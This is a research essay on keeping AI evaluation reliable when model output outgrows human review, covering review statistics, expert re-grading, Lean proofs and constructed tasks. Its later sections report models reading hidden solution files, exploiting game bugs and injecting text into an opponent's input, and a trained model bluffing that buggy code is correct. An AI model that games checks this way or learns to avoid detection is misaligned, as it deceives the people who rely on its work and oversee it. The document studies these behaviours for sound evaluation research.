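*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, and by the end of the study it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Total volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5 times.

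The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning a comment written by a person, fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

A shortage of reviewer time alone could explain those numbers, even if AI code had become no harder to judge. Each pull request had about half as many reviewers available as before (1.5 / 3.1 = 48%), and the share with a substantive review fell by about as much, to 54% of its earlier level.

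The effect on quality is harder to see. Reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, became slightly rarer as a share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss undiscovered defects. An error that nobody notices doesn't lead to a revert, so an evaluator would also expect flat revert rates if errors had become harder to notice.

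The company had unusually generous access to AI tools, so its experience may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined a wider group of 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI, comparing early 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. The share of pull requests that received a human review stayed close to 80% among those with no detectable AI use. It fell from about half to below 30% among those from 42 high-volume accounts, which used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter.

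The number of review comments per 1,000 lines of code fell much further. By June 2026 it was 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use and 46% for the rest. By then, the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying the two suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, on nearly three times the code.

The fall in comments doesn't prove that people were reading less carefully. The line counts include generated files, and automated reviewers may now catch small problems that people used to mention. The division into AI and non-AI work is also blurred, since many AI tools leave no trace in the record. But developers describe the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that AI-assisted work adds to reviewers' burden and can lead to fatigue and to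 shallow or skipped reviews. It also cites the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too hard for experts. Their data support the claim about volume, but they didn't measure difficulty.

### Too much to read or too hard to judge

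If reviewers lack only time, sampling solves the evaluator's problem. A random sample of 700 claims measures an error rate of 10% to within about 2.2 percentage points, whether the model wrote ten thousand claims or ten million. Detecting that a problem exists takes an even smaller sample. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an independent examiner without help from AI. If one in ten pieces of work would fail, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure.

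The sample has to be random, because the pull requests that people still review at He and colleagues' company are probably not typical. Reviewers may give their time to the changes that look risky. Sampling restores the measurement, but it doesn't fix the errors in unread work or correct training rewards based on approvals that nobody thought about.

When work is too hard to judge, the measurement also stops improving. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows both problems. The manuscripts, produced by an unreleased model, cover 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to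 Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

If every Lean proof is sound and states what its manuscript claims, up to 58% of the main results could still be wrong, because that share has no label. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. This is an informed guess, since he could not have read them all.

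Checking is difficult partly because few specialists have time to read hundreds of long manuscripts. Some manuscripts may also be hard for specialists to understand even when they have the time. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The reason may be bad writing rather than difficult mathematics. If so, a clearer version would make the result checkable again.

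An evaluator could separate the causes by drawing a random sample and giving experts as long as they need. Suppose the sample contains 60 of the main results without Lean proofs, and the experts settle 45 of them, finding three wrong, but cannot settle the other 15. The error rate in the sample then lies between 5% and 30%, depending on how many of those 15 are wrong. Tripling the sample would estimate both limits more precisely but leave them about 25 points apart. If the experts could settle all 60 given enough time, the only shortage would be of reading hours.

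The sample would still cover only the published results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the ones it failed to solve. A study of where errors occur would need a random sample of all the attempts, including the failures.

### Whether checking stays easier than producing

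How quickly models will surpass their raters depends partly on whether people can judge work they couldn't have produced. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that they usually can. Many mathematical puzzles have solutions that are hard to find but quick to confirm. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they play badly, buyers can compare phones they couldn't build, and reviewers spend far less time on a paper than its authors did. If safety research is also easier to judge than to do, people could train models to outperform them at it by rewarding good work.

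John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that the mathematical examples come from a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy the solutions are to check, so checking them is easy by definition. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

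Wentworth's example is extreme because the checker gets an arbitrary program and no help from its author. An author who wants to be understood can choose a program that obviously stops, or supply a proof that it does. Lean proofs serve this purpose in mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. The October release was far larger and had them for fewer than half of its main results. Lean also can't help with claims that nobody knows how to state formally, such as what an experiment implies about a future model.

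Leike's everyday examples have a different weakness. Judging which of two products is better overall is often easier than building either, but the judgement can miss the same hidden fault every time. A buyer can compare two phone screens in a shop, for example, but can't see that one phone's battery will fail in two years. Hidden faults like this are the ones that matter for error placement. Also, one failing input proves that a program has a bug, but showing that it has none may require considering every possible input.

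Even if Leike is right about effort, raters can fall behind. Suppose checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as a person would need to produce it, and a team has just enough time to check everything. If a model triples the output, the team can check only a third of it, even though each piece is as easy to check as before.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, expects the answer to vary with the type of work. He is most optimistic about research that people can test with experiments or formal proofs, and less so about conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. Experts already disagree about which alignment research is good.

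Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A reviewer who knows that a colleague is careful and trying to get things right needs less evidence from the text itself. Such knowledge is harder to get about an AI system, so a reviewer may be able to check an argument from a trusted colleague but not the same argument from a model.

Leike's and Wentworth's positions lead to different predictions about the share of claims that raters can check given unlimited time. On Leike's view, that share should stay high as models improve, and evaluators can keep the test going by sampling and paying for more time. On Wentworth's, it should fall towards zero for some kinds of work, and the limits on the error rate will widen to include almost every possible value. Studies by Bodkin and colleagues and by He and colleagues can't settle the matter because they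 recorded what reviewers did under time pressure. An evaluator could test the predictions by giving the same panel unlimited time on random samples from successive models and measuring the share separately for each kind of work.

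## Re-grading a sample with experts and stronger checkers

Whether a claim can be checked depends on the rater, so an evaluator can recover part of the error-placement test by using stronger graders. A claim is expert-settled if the ordinary rater can't check it but a stronger grader can decide it, and unsettled if no available grader can decide it.

Claims that experts settle still belong to the uncheckable group, because the people who trained the model couldn't check them. The experts add true labels, which let the evaluator estimate e_U, the error rate on that group. This works only if the experts' verdicts weren't used in training, because otherwise the model could have learned what they miss.

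### Drawing and grading the sample

The evaluator sorts the uncheckable claims into groups of similar claims (strata), such as interpretations of data or steps in a proof, and samples at random from each group. This keeps rare kinds of claim in the sample and lets the evaluator send each claim to someone in the right field.

When strata differ in size, the evaluator should weight each stratum's error rate by its share of the claims. Suppose 760 of the 950 uncheckable claims are interpretations and 190 are proof steps, and the evaluator draws 100 of each. If experts find 10% of the interpretations and 30% of the proof steps wrong, the estimate for all 950 is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. The unweighted average, 20%, is too high because proof steps are half the sample but only a fifth of the claims.

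Graders shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote a claim, because someone who expects the trained model to mislead will look harder for faults in its work. The evaluator shuffles the claims from both checkpoints together and strips out formatting that differs between them. The style may still reveal the source, so the evaluator should ask the graders afterwards to guess which checkpoint wrote each claim. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding failed.

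Two experts then grade each claim separately. If the claim answers a question, they can work out their own answer before reading the model's, so that a persuasive explanation doesn't bias them. Similarly, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a benchmark, engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before seeing what an automated analysis had concluded.

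When most claims are true, two experts can agree often by chance alone. If each approved 85% of claims at random, they would agree on 74.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Two experts who each approve 85% of claims and agree on 90% have a kappa of (90 − 74.5) / (100 − 74.5) = 0.61.

A third expert adjudicates the disagreements and should be free to call a claim unsettled. This expert should be blinded in the same way as the others. In *HEART-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about whether models make choices that suit a fictional character, four outside experts reviewed 176 questions, two from each of 88 strata. Three of them picked the best answer without seeing the official one, and all three matched it on 157 questions (89%). The fourth reviewed the other 19 and upheld the official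 answer every time, but this agreement is weaker evidence because that expert knew which answer was official.

Finally, the evaluator mixes in controls, claims already known to be true or false, to measure how often the experts are wrong. The controls have to be as hard to judge as the real claims, because human graders, like the probes that Wen and colleagues discuss, may catch planted faults far more easily than ones that arise in training. Using too few controls also makes the estimate imprecise. If experts catch 40 of 50 false controls, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

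### A worked example

In the harder of the earlier examples, the rater can check only 50 of the 1,000 claims from each checkpoint. Here the evaluator draws 200 of the 950 uncheckable claims from each checkpoint, and the experts settle 120 of each 200. The last two columns show how much uncertainty each of the four rates contributes. The variance of a rate e measured on n claims is e(1 − e)/n, given here in squared percentage points.

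| Group | Wrong before | Wrong after | Change | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 5 of 50 (10%) | 1 of 50 (2%) | −8 points | 18.0 | 3.9 |
| Expert-settled | 12 of 120 (10%) | 18 of 120 (15%) | +5 points | 7.5 | 10.6 |

The signature is 5 − (−8) = 13 points. The four variances add up to 40, so the standard error is √40, or 6.3 points, and the 95% interval is 13 ± 1.96 × 6.3, or about 1 to 25 points.

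That formula is rough when one of the counts is a single error. Combining Wilson intervals, which are more accurate for small counts, gives a range of about 0 to 27 points. Zero is just inside that range, so the result is borderline.

The 50 checkable claims contribute 55% of the variance (21.9 of the 40), although they are easy to grade. Adding more of them would narrow the interval more than further expert work would. With 200 checkable claims per checkpoint and the same error rates, the simple interval shrinks to about 3.5 to 22.5 points. Doubling the expert-settled claims to 240 instead gives only about 2 to 24.

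Sorting more claims by kind also takes less expert time than doubling the expert sample. Another 3,000 claims from each checkpoint would yield about 150 more checkable ones, which ordinary raters can grade. Doubling the expert sample would add 400 claims. If two experts spend half an hour each on every claim, that is 400 hours on top of the 400 they have already worked.

### The claims that experts can't settle

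The 15% error rate after training covers only the 120 of 200 claims that the experts settled. If the other 80 are all correct, 18 of the 200 are wrong, or 9%. If all 80 are wrong, the rate is 98 in 200, or 49%. The same calculation gives 6% to 46% before training. The signature for the whole uncheckable group could therefore be between −29 and +51 points.

These are extreme cases, and the evaluator can ask how strange the unsettled claims would have to be to overturn the result. They make up 40% of the sample at both checkpoints. If their error rate changed by D points over training, the signature is

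0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × D + 8 = 11 + 0.4D.

The result disappears only if errors fell by 27.5 points among the unsettled claims while rising by 5 points among the settled ones. This would require more than a quarter of the unsettled claims to have been wrong to begin with. The direction of the result is therefore more robust than its size, though sampling uncertainty still applies.

Re-grading has also narrowed the range for the model's overall error rate after training. With only the rater's verdicts, the rate could be anywhere between 0.1% and 95.1%. With the experts' verdicts, it is between about 9% and 47%. The range is still 38 points wide, before allowing for sampling error, because 38% of all the claims remain unsettled. Leaving these claims out of the published figures would hide that uncertainty and probably make the model look better, since claims that experts can't decide are likely to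 be hard for the model too.

### How often experts are wrong

The example treats the experts' verdicts as true. Difficult benchmarks, whose official answers come from experts, give some idea of how safe that is.

GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was an early attempt to write questions that only specialists could answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65% right, or 74% excluding questions they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, despite spending over 30 minutes on average with web access. The experts were clearly stronger graders, but one expert is not enough to establish a correct label. A harder subset of 198 questions, fewer than half the total, includes only those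 that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

Experts can miss many errors when they review quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a later benchmark, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Reviewers with graduate degrees vetted the questions but did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, then examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to a forum post, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, it found that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers directly conflicted with published evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the company combined human review with AI analysis.

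In the exam organisers' own check of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Counting every answer that at least one reviewer disputed would have raised the figure to 25%, so more than a quarter of these objections were dropped after discussion with other reviewers and the question's author. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. The organisers put disagreement at 15.4% for the whole public set.

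A rebuttal from the author worked well there because the author was a specialist with no reason to mislead anyone. When experts re-grade model output, the author is the model, and if it has learned to defend wrong answers well, its rebuttal could persuade an expert to drop a correct objection. Having another expert argue for the claim is safer.

The most thorough re-examination comes from Alibaba, which develops its own models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined outside experts, repeated attempts by several models and internal adjudicators. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and corrected 1,143, some for ambiguous wording or faulty notation rather than a wrong answer. They marked the other 689, or 28%, as uncertain, because experts still disagreed or because an answer needed unusual assumptions, outside authorities or knowledge the team lacked. They tagged each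 uncertain question with the kind of specialist who might resolve it. An evaluator could use similar tags to separate claims that need a particular specialist from those that no one may be able to check.

The way the organisers chose the questions probably made the answers look worse than experts' answers usually are. They accepted only questions that leading models failed, and almost any model will fail a question whose official answer is wrong. They logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to review. If each attempt had been a separate question and 4% had wrong official answers, all 2,800 of those could have passed the filter and made up more than a fifth of the questions sent to review. A random sample of claims avoids this selection bias.

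OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a similar problem in software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each of which had passed independent vetting by three engineers in 2024. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that one model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct programs. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole set is faulty.

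OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after auditing the benchmark. An automated filter picked out 286 of its 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The gap was widest for tests that let incomplete programs pass, the fault most like a rater's blind spot. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

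In a forum post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent auditor who went through all 731 tasks put the unsolvable share at 15–24%. OpenAI's figures include tasks whose tests are too lenient, which are still solvable. Excluding those tasks lowers OpenAI's figures to about 23% and 25%, closer to the auditor's range.

Experts can miss many errors even in mathematics, where they seem likely to be most reliable. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the 350 problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, and 42% had errors. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve. The research institute Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, according to its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Every model's score rose, but the rankings stayed broadly the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

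Mistakes that affect every model equally can leave a ranking intact, but the error-placement test depends on the rates themselves. The evaluator can correct them with the controls. Let *a* be the share of wrong claims that experts approve and *b* the share of right ones they reject. Then

true error rate = (observed error rate − b) / (1 − a − b).

With *a* at 20% and *b* at 5%, the observed rates of 10% and 15% in the worked example become 6.7% and 13.3%, so the rise over training is 6.7 points rather than 5. Grading mistakes that stay the same across checkpoints therefore shrink the measured difference but don't reverse it.

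The correction fails if the trained model's errors are harder for experts to spot, which is the possibility being tested. Suppose *a* is 20% for the earlier checkpoint and 40% for the later one. The true rate after training is then 18.2%, but an evaluator who used 20% for both would report it as 13.3%. Controls should therefore include natural errors from each checkpoint, such as errors found only after longer study.

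### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean can check a proof without an expert having to follow it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original claim, but a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. For the claims it can handle, Lean is a stronger grader than any mathematician, and the evaluator doesn't have to know the answer in advance.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, built a benchmark on this basis. It has 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and an AI system scores only by proving or disproving one in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI, which links to the public Lean proofs. Before August, most graders would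 have struggled to judge a claim to have resolved any of these 17.

Proofs settle true claims far more readily than false ones, because a model's failure to prove a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Showing that it is false takes a formal disproof or a counterexample. If an evaluator counted only claims with Lean proofs as expert-settled, the error rate among them would be zero for every model.

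In the worked example, suppose Lean confirms 30 of the 80 unsettled claims from the later checkpoint and disproves 5. The possible range for the error rate in the sample of 200 then narrows from 9%–49% to 11.5%–34%, because the proofs lower the upper limit and the disproofs raise the lower one.

Lean can't help with most of what people ask models. A formal proof can show that a program meets a precise specification, but not that the specification describes what the customer needs.

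### Outcomes that arrive later

Some claims can be checked later. A model may predict that a compound will bind to a protein, that a change will halve a server's response time, or that a company will miss its next debt payment. A laboratory test, a week of measurements, or the outcome on the payment date will show whether the prediction was right, without anyone having to follow the model's reasoning.

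Outcomes can serve as labels only if the evaluator writes down each claim, its deadline and what would count as a failure before the result is known. Otherwise people can reinterpret vague predictions to fit whatever happened. The evaluator must also follow up a random sample, including claims that nobody acted on. A company that tests only the compounds its chemists liked will learn the model's error rate for those compounds but not for the rest.

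An outcome can show whether a conclusion was right, but it is weak evidence about the argument for it, since a model can be right for bad reasons. A forecast that gave an event a 70% chance also isn't wrong just because the event didn't happen. Checking such forecasts requires looking at many of them to see whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Some errors, such as unnoticed software defects, have no visible outcome for years.

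The delay makes outcomes less useful to a developer about to release a model. If a claim takes two years to resolve, the developer may have released several more models by the time the label arrives. Late labels are still useful for judging the experts. An evaluator who keeps the experts' original verdicts can later count how many false claims the experts approved, using the model's own errors rather than planted ones.

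### When models pass the experts as well

The main objection to re-grading is that it only postpones the problem. As models improve, they will surpass the experts too. The group of outputs that experts can settle will then shrink, as the group that raters could check did, and the comparison will fail again.

The objection identifies a real trend, and benchmark audits suggest that it is already well advanced in some subjects. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, errors that the mathematicians who wrote and vetted them had missed. By June, Claude Fable 5 was solving 88% of the hardest tier, according to Digital Applied.

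Even so, Epoch AI had people review the flagged problems before it published the corrected set. Experts who miss an error on their own can often confirm it once someone points it out, so with help they can identify more errors than their unaided record suggests. AI critics that assist graders may increase that number further. OpenAI also reports that benchmark flaws have recently become easier to find because better models can inspect the tasks in more depth.

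Using a model as the grader is riskier because models trained on similar material can share mistakes. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 official answers without knowing how other models had answered. Of its 136 objections, 125 survived a second reviewer instructed to defend the official answer. On 94 questions, all twelve models missed the official answer and at least eight chose the same alternative. The objection stood on 59 of these, and on 45 the reviewer's own answer matched the models' shared answer. The official answers may have been wrong, or the reviewer and the models may have made the same mistake. Errors that all the graders miss need other methods.

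An evaluator can notice when the experts fall behind. The simplest sign is that the same panel settles a smaller share of claims in the same time. With samples of 200 claims, a drop from 120 settled to 100 is only just distinguishable from chance.

That sign is not enough, because experts may not realise that a model has surpassed them. They may keep approving claims confidently, which would keep the settled share high while their accuracy drops. The 80% rule for ordinary raters applies to experts too. If they fail it on controls of a given kind, the evaluator should treat claims of that kind as unsettled, however sure the experts are.

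Expert re-grading can also stop being useful when errors become rare, even if the experts are as accurate as before. Suppose they catch 80% of wrong claims and reject 5% of right ones. If the model is wrong 15% of the time, they mark about 16% of its claims as wrong, and roughly three-quarters of those are wrong. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, they mark just under 6% as wrong, but only about one in seven of those is. The formula can correct for this if *b* is exactly 5%. But if the controls show only that *b* is between 3% and 7%, the true error rate could be anything from zero to about 3.6%, and an evaluator couldn't tell whether a later model had tripled its hidden errors. If adjudicators, proofs or outcomes overturn a growing share of expert objections, that is a warning that this point is near.

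Developers can also train the model on the experts' verdicts. Moya and colleagues show that such labels can repair a flawed reward, but in one of their simulations, simply penalising the errors that auditors found made correct responses rarer too at first. They avoided this with a correction that left the growth in accepted responses unchanged, so any probability the errors lost went to correct responses. Their guarantee assumes that the audits cover every accepted error. If experts miss some, the model can learn to make the errors they miss, as it could with the original raters. Developers who want to keep measuring these errors should hold back a separate panel whose verdicts are never used in the training reward.

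All of these warning signs except the settled share depend on claims whose truth someone knows independently of the experts. Such claims are easy to find while experts can write them by hand, but they become scarce at the limit of human knowledge. Later proofs and outcomes supply a few, but slowly and only in some subjects.

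## Building tasks whose answers only the evaluator knows

When experts can no longer verify enough of a model's claims, an evaluator can use constructed tasks, whose answers the evaluator knows but the rater, or the reward used in training, can't check. These tasks provide the true labels that experts can't, in as large a sample as the sample-size calculation requires. Errors on these tasks don't show that the model makes the same errors in real work.

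### Limiting the rater

The oldest method is sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues tested in an early experiment in 2022. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the design, a non-expert supervises a model whose work they can't judge, and an expert who can judge it scores the result. The researchers then measure how far the model falls short of what it achieves under expert supervision.

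To use this design for the error-placement test, an evaluator starts with questions that experts have already answered, such as questions about a long document. The evaluator picks raters who can't work out the answers, perhaps because they have little time or can't see the document, and confirms this by checking that they fail the 80% rule on true and false examples. The evaluator then trains one copy of the model on these raters' verdicts and another copy, from the same checkpoint, on the experts' answers, and scores both on new questions.

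Training a copy of the model on the experts' answers helps to distinguish misleading errors from lack of ability. Suppose that, on claims the raters can't check, the model's error rate is 12% before training, 20% after training on the raters' judgments and 5% after training on the experts' answers. Lack of ability can't explain most of the 20%, because a copy of the same model learned to avoid those errors when they lowered its reward.

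Only the rater should lack the information. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the model lacked it too.

The errors raters miss also depend on how the raters are limited. A rater who can't see a document will miss invented quotations, while a rater who has the document but little training will miss faulty reasoning about it. In sandwiching, the evaluator chooses these limits, so the raters' blind spots may differ from those of an expert whom a model has surpassed.

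The design also needs experts who are more accurate than the model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that followed up Bowman and colleagues' work by comparing structured help for human judges with open consultancy, in which people just consult the model. Structured help gave no overall advantage in either study, including the second, which recruited more committed participants and let them check facts online without restriction. The researchers note that it is hard for a person and a model together to beat a model that is already highly accurate. An evaluator has a similar problem when the model matches the expert, because the expert's answers are then no better a standard than the model's own.

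### Planting errors and shortcuts

A second approach is to plant errors. The evaluator takes an output known to be correct, changes one thing, confirms that the change makes it wrong, and shows raters the altered and unaltered versions in random order. Their verdicts give a false approval rate for each kind of error.

Computer programs suit this method well because tests can confirm that a change introduced a bug. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) started with 974 short Python problems and made single changes to the reference solutions, such as swapping a comparison or shifting a number by one. They kept an altered program only if it failed at least one hidden test that the original passed. This gave them 7,358 buggy programs for 726 of the problems.

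Planting errors lets the evaluator again compare what raters catch with what they miss, but because the evaluator made the errors, they don't show where the model would put its own. To find that out, the evaluator can plant a shortcut, a way for the model to gain approval without doing the work, and record whether the model takes it.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind called Hack-Verifiable TextArena. It wraps 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship, in a mock file system that the model can explore. Some games have a hidden file with the solution, and some have visible source code with a bug that lets a player break the rules. In two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's instructions and another lets the model insert text into what the opponent reads. Software between the model and the game handles every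 action and flags any use of a shortcut, so nobody has to interpret a transcript.

Twelve models took a shortcut in 17.2% of runs on average, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates varied widely between shortcuts. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a bug in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 opened the solution in 10% of runs and read the opponent's instructions in 60%. The bug figures come from about 25 runs per model, so one more exploit would raise a model's figure by about four percentage points.

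In separate experiments with five models, shortcuts became more common for most models and games as the games got harder. Forbidding shortcuts reduced their use but didn't end it. In longer runs of ten Wordle games, a model that had used the hidden solution once almost always used it again.

Some of these cases are ambiguous, because the Wordle instructions didn't forbid reading other files. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident.

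In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to more realistic work. They added a folder named "admin", containing the reference solution and tests, to each of 89 command-line tasks from an existing benchmark. File watchers logged every access to these files. Five models attempted all the tasks under five sets of instructions, ranging from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table gives the share of runs in which the model opened the planted files.

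| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

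Roth and colleagues regard the second column of results as the most realistic, since a developer can ask a model not to cheat but can't list shortcuts nobody has found yet. The general warning roughly halved the rate for four models. Gemini's rate rose by 12 points, but with about 87 runs in each condition, chance could explain the difference.

The rates are a lower bound on cheating, because the watchers don't detect a model that cheats without touching the folder. They may also overstate misleading behaviour. Roth and colleagues say a note in each folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the text they print only explains what the folder contains. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. This run was logged as a hack, but it misled nobody. An evaluator interested in misleading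 errors should therefore also record whether the model disclosed what it did.

Both benchmarks compare finished models, so neither shows the effect of training. To look for the error-placement signature, an evaluator would run the tasks on checkpoints from before and after training and plant two kinds of shortcut, one that the training reward detects and penalises and one that only the evaluator's log records. If training reduced the use of the first kind but not the second, the model would have learned to avoid detection rather than to stop cheating.

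Results from one kind of shortcut don't carry over to others. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other tests of cheating by coding agents. The models cheated on 78–100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by cheating, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted folders but least often on ImpossibleBench.

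### Generating problems together with their answers

The third approach is to write a program that draws a random problem and computes its answer. The program can also change one detail to flip the answer, producing two problems that look alike. A flawed checker that tests only part of what matters supplies the training reward, while an exact checker scores every output without influencing training. This makes the full error-placement comparison possible again, with true labels on both sides at every checkpoint.

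Bottman and Oblomkov generated problems in Datalog, a small logic language. Each problem has 20 statements, some of them given as facts, and rules for deriving further statements. The model has to determine whether a target statement follows. A computer can list everything that follows, so the answer is certain. Replacing one condition in one rule gives a twin problem in which the target no longer follows.

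They used the altered Python programs in the same way, pairing each buggy program with the correct original. The model either says that a program is correct, or says that it is buggy and gives an input on which it fails. Tests can confirm that a program fails on a given input but generally can't confirm that a program is correct, so every "correct" verdict earns a fixed reward *b*. A "buggy" verdict earns *r* if the program fails on the given input, and nothing otherwise. They had hidden tests that could have checked every verdict, but they kept them out of the reward so that each buggy program would stand in for one whose bug the tests miss.

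#### The threshold

Calling a buggy program correct is a bluff that always earns *b*. An honest attempt earns *r* only when the model finds a working input, which happens with probability *p*, so it earns *pr* on average. Bottman and Oblomkov trained with a method that generates eight answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Any group containing both kinds of answer should then favour honesty on average if *pr* exceeds *b*, or

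*pr*/*b* > 1.

Before this training, 73.5% of the failing inputs proposed by their main code model, which had three billion parameters, worked on new buggy programs. With *b* at 0.3, honest attempts should earn more than bluffs on average once *r* exceeds 0.3/0.735 = 0.408. If *r* is 0.388, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.735 × 0.388 = 0.285, which is less than the 0.3 for bluffing, and *pr*/*b* is 0.95. In a group with four bluffs and four honest attempts, the average reward is 0.2925, so bluffs score 0.0075 above it and honest attempts 0.0075 below. The difference is tiny, but bluffs score higher on average in every mixed group.

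The table shows this model's results after 100 steps of training. The last two columns are calculated from the first two results columns, using the equal numbers of buggy and correct programs in the test set and assuming that the model always gave one of the two verdicts.

| *r* | *pr*/*b* | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | "Correct" verdicts that are wrong | "Buggy" verdicts that are wrong |
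|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 66% | 80% | 30% | 23% |
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% | none given |
| 0.51 | 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 39% | 7% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 25% | 22% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 13% | 55 in 148 (37%) |

Below the threshold, the model called every program correct, and half of those verdicts were wrong. It also stopped making the only claims that the reward could check. It had made plenty of these before training, but an evaluator who saw only the finished model would have had no checkable claims to use for comparison. A model can therefore stop producing checkable claims because it has learned which claims to avoid, even if it doesn't outperform anyone.

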